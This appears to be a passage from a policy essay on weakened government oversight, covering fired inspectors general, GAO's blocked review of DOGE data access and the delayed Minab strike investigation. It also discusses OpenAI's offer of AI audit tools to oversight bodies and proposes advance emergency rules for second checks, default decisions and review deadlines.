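Outside the Pentagon, *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies. Audit records are useful only to reviewers who are allowed to see them, and GAO can't always get the records it needs. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes GAO's review of how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting team, had used data at six agencies. Some of the agencies withheld records, two challenged GAO's authority to investigate, and GAO could not establish the full extent of the team's access.

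Congress has had little more success with Minab. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date by 26 October, but EconoTimes found that the Pentagon had announced none by 23 October. Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. An unnamed official told Egypt Independent that the findings had reached Central Command in April, but were delayed because the failures went back years and needed more study. Both explanations could be true. After US forces destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon released a redacted investigation in under seven months and disciplined 16 people.

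In October the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on the use of AI in military operations, including how long agencies keep the related documents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Retention is a sensible place to start, because an agency can delete prompts and drafts long before anyone asks for them. Several nonprofits want investigations of the administration to be accompanied by stronger oversight in general (Newhouse, 2026, *Good government groups see an opening to rebuild — and reform — agency oversight*).

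OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an August 2026 announcement, promises tools, training and expertise to the bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. The offer is worth $5 million and includes credits for OpenAI's models, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *運用 AI 監督 AI OpenAI 投入 500 萬美元助攻政府國安監管* (2026). Reviewers would try out software that examines the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a decision. OpenAI wants the software to work with other companies' models where possible.

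Such software could help a small staff search thousands of records, and these are the right records to search. But OpenAI also sells models to governments, so it would be supplying tools to the people who may have to investigate its products. An oversight body could reduce this conflict by testing the tools on cases with known faults, repeating important searches with a competitor's model, and keeping enough money of its own to stop using OpenAI's tools. The offer doesn't solve the problem GAO faced, because software can't analyse records that an agency refuses to hand over.

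### What emergency rules should fix in advance

An emergency leaves little time to settle who decides, so the rules have to settle it beforehand. For the flood office, they should name the official who can order an evacuation and a deputy who takes over if that official doesn't respond within five minutes. They should also name who is responsible for the gauges, the model and the staffing, because otherwise the record will identify only the official named on the order.

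The rules should list what triggers a second check. Good triggers are facts that software or a clerk can recognise without judgement: an expired record, advice that changes when one source is removed, a protected building nearby, or an objection from any staff member. Someone other than the first approver should do the check, using a different source.

Planners can work out whether they have enough people to do the checks. If 5% of 1,000 targets trigger a 20-minute check, the checks would take one person about 17 hours, or a team of three less than six. If half of the targets trigger one, they would take one person 167 hours, and the commander has to find more staff or strike fewer targets on the first day. Loosening the triggers would also keep the work on schedule, so the person responsible for the schedule shouldn't be able to loosen them alone.

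When checks are unfinished, the default decision should depend on which mistake would be worse. For a planned strike on a building that poses no immediate threat, the default should be not to strike, because the building will probably still be there tomorrow. If a river is rising, the default could be to evacuate.

Emergency powers should end on a fixed date, because the hurried procedures of the first night can otherwise become routine. If the flood office lets one person approve what normally takes two, that permission might lapse after 72 hours unless somebody outside the office renews it and writes down why. The yearly certification that M-25-21 requires for waivers would be far too slow for this.

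Finally, agencies should settle before a crisis who will conduct the review, what records reviewers can demand and when they will publish. Civil aviation is a useful model. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and, if possible, a final one within 12 months. They also keep the safety investigation separate from any proceedings to assign blame, so that witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. A flood office or a military command could do the same, with a separate body deciding on discipline. A deadline set before the incident is harder to move for political reasons, and an agency that missed it would have to explain why publicly.

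The reviewers should also examine a random sample of decisions that ended well. An official who approves 200 recommendations without reading them has made the same mistake whether or not one of them leads to a strike on a school. Only a review that includes uneventful decisions will find that mistake before it causes harm.
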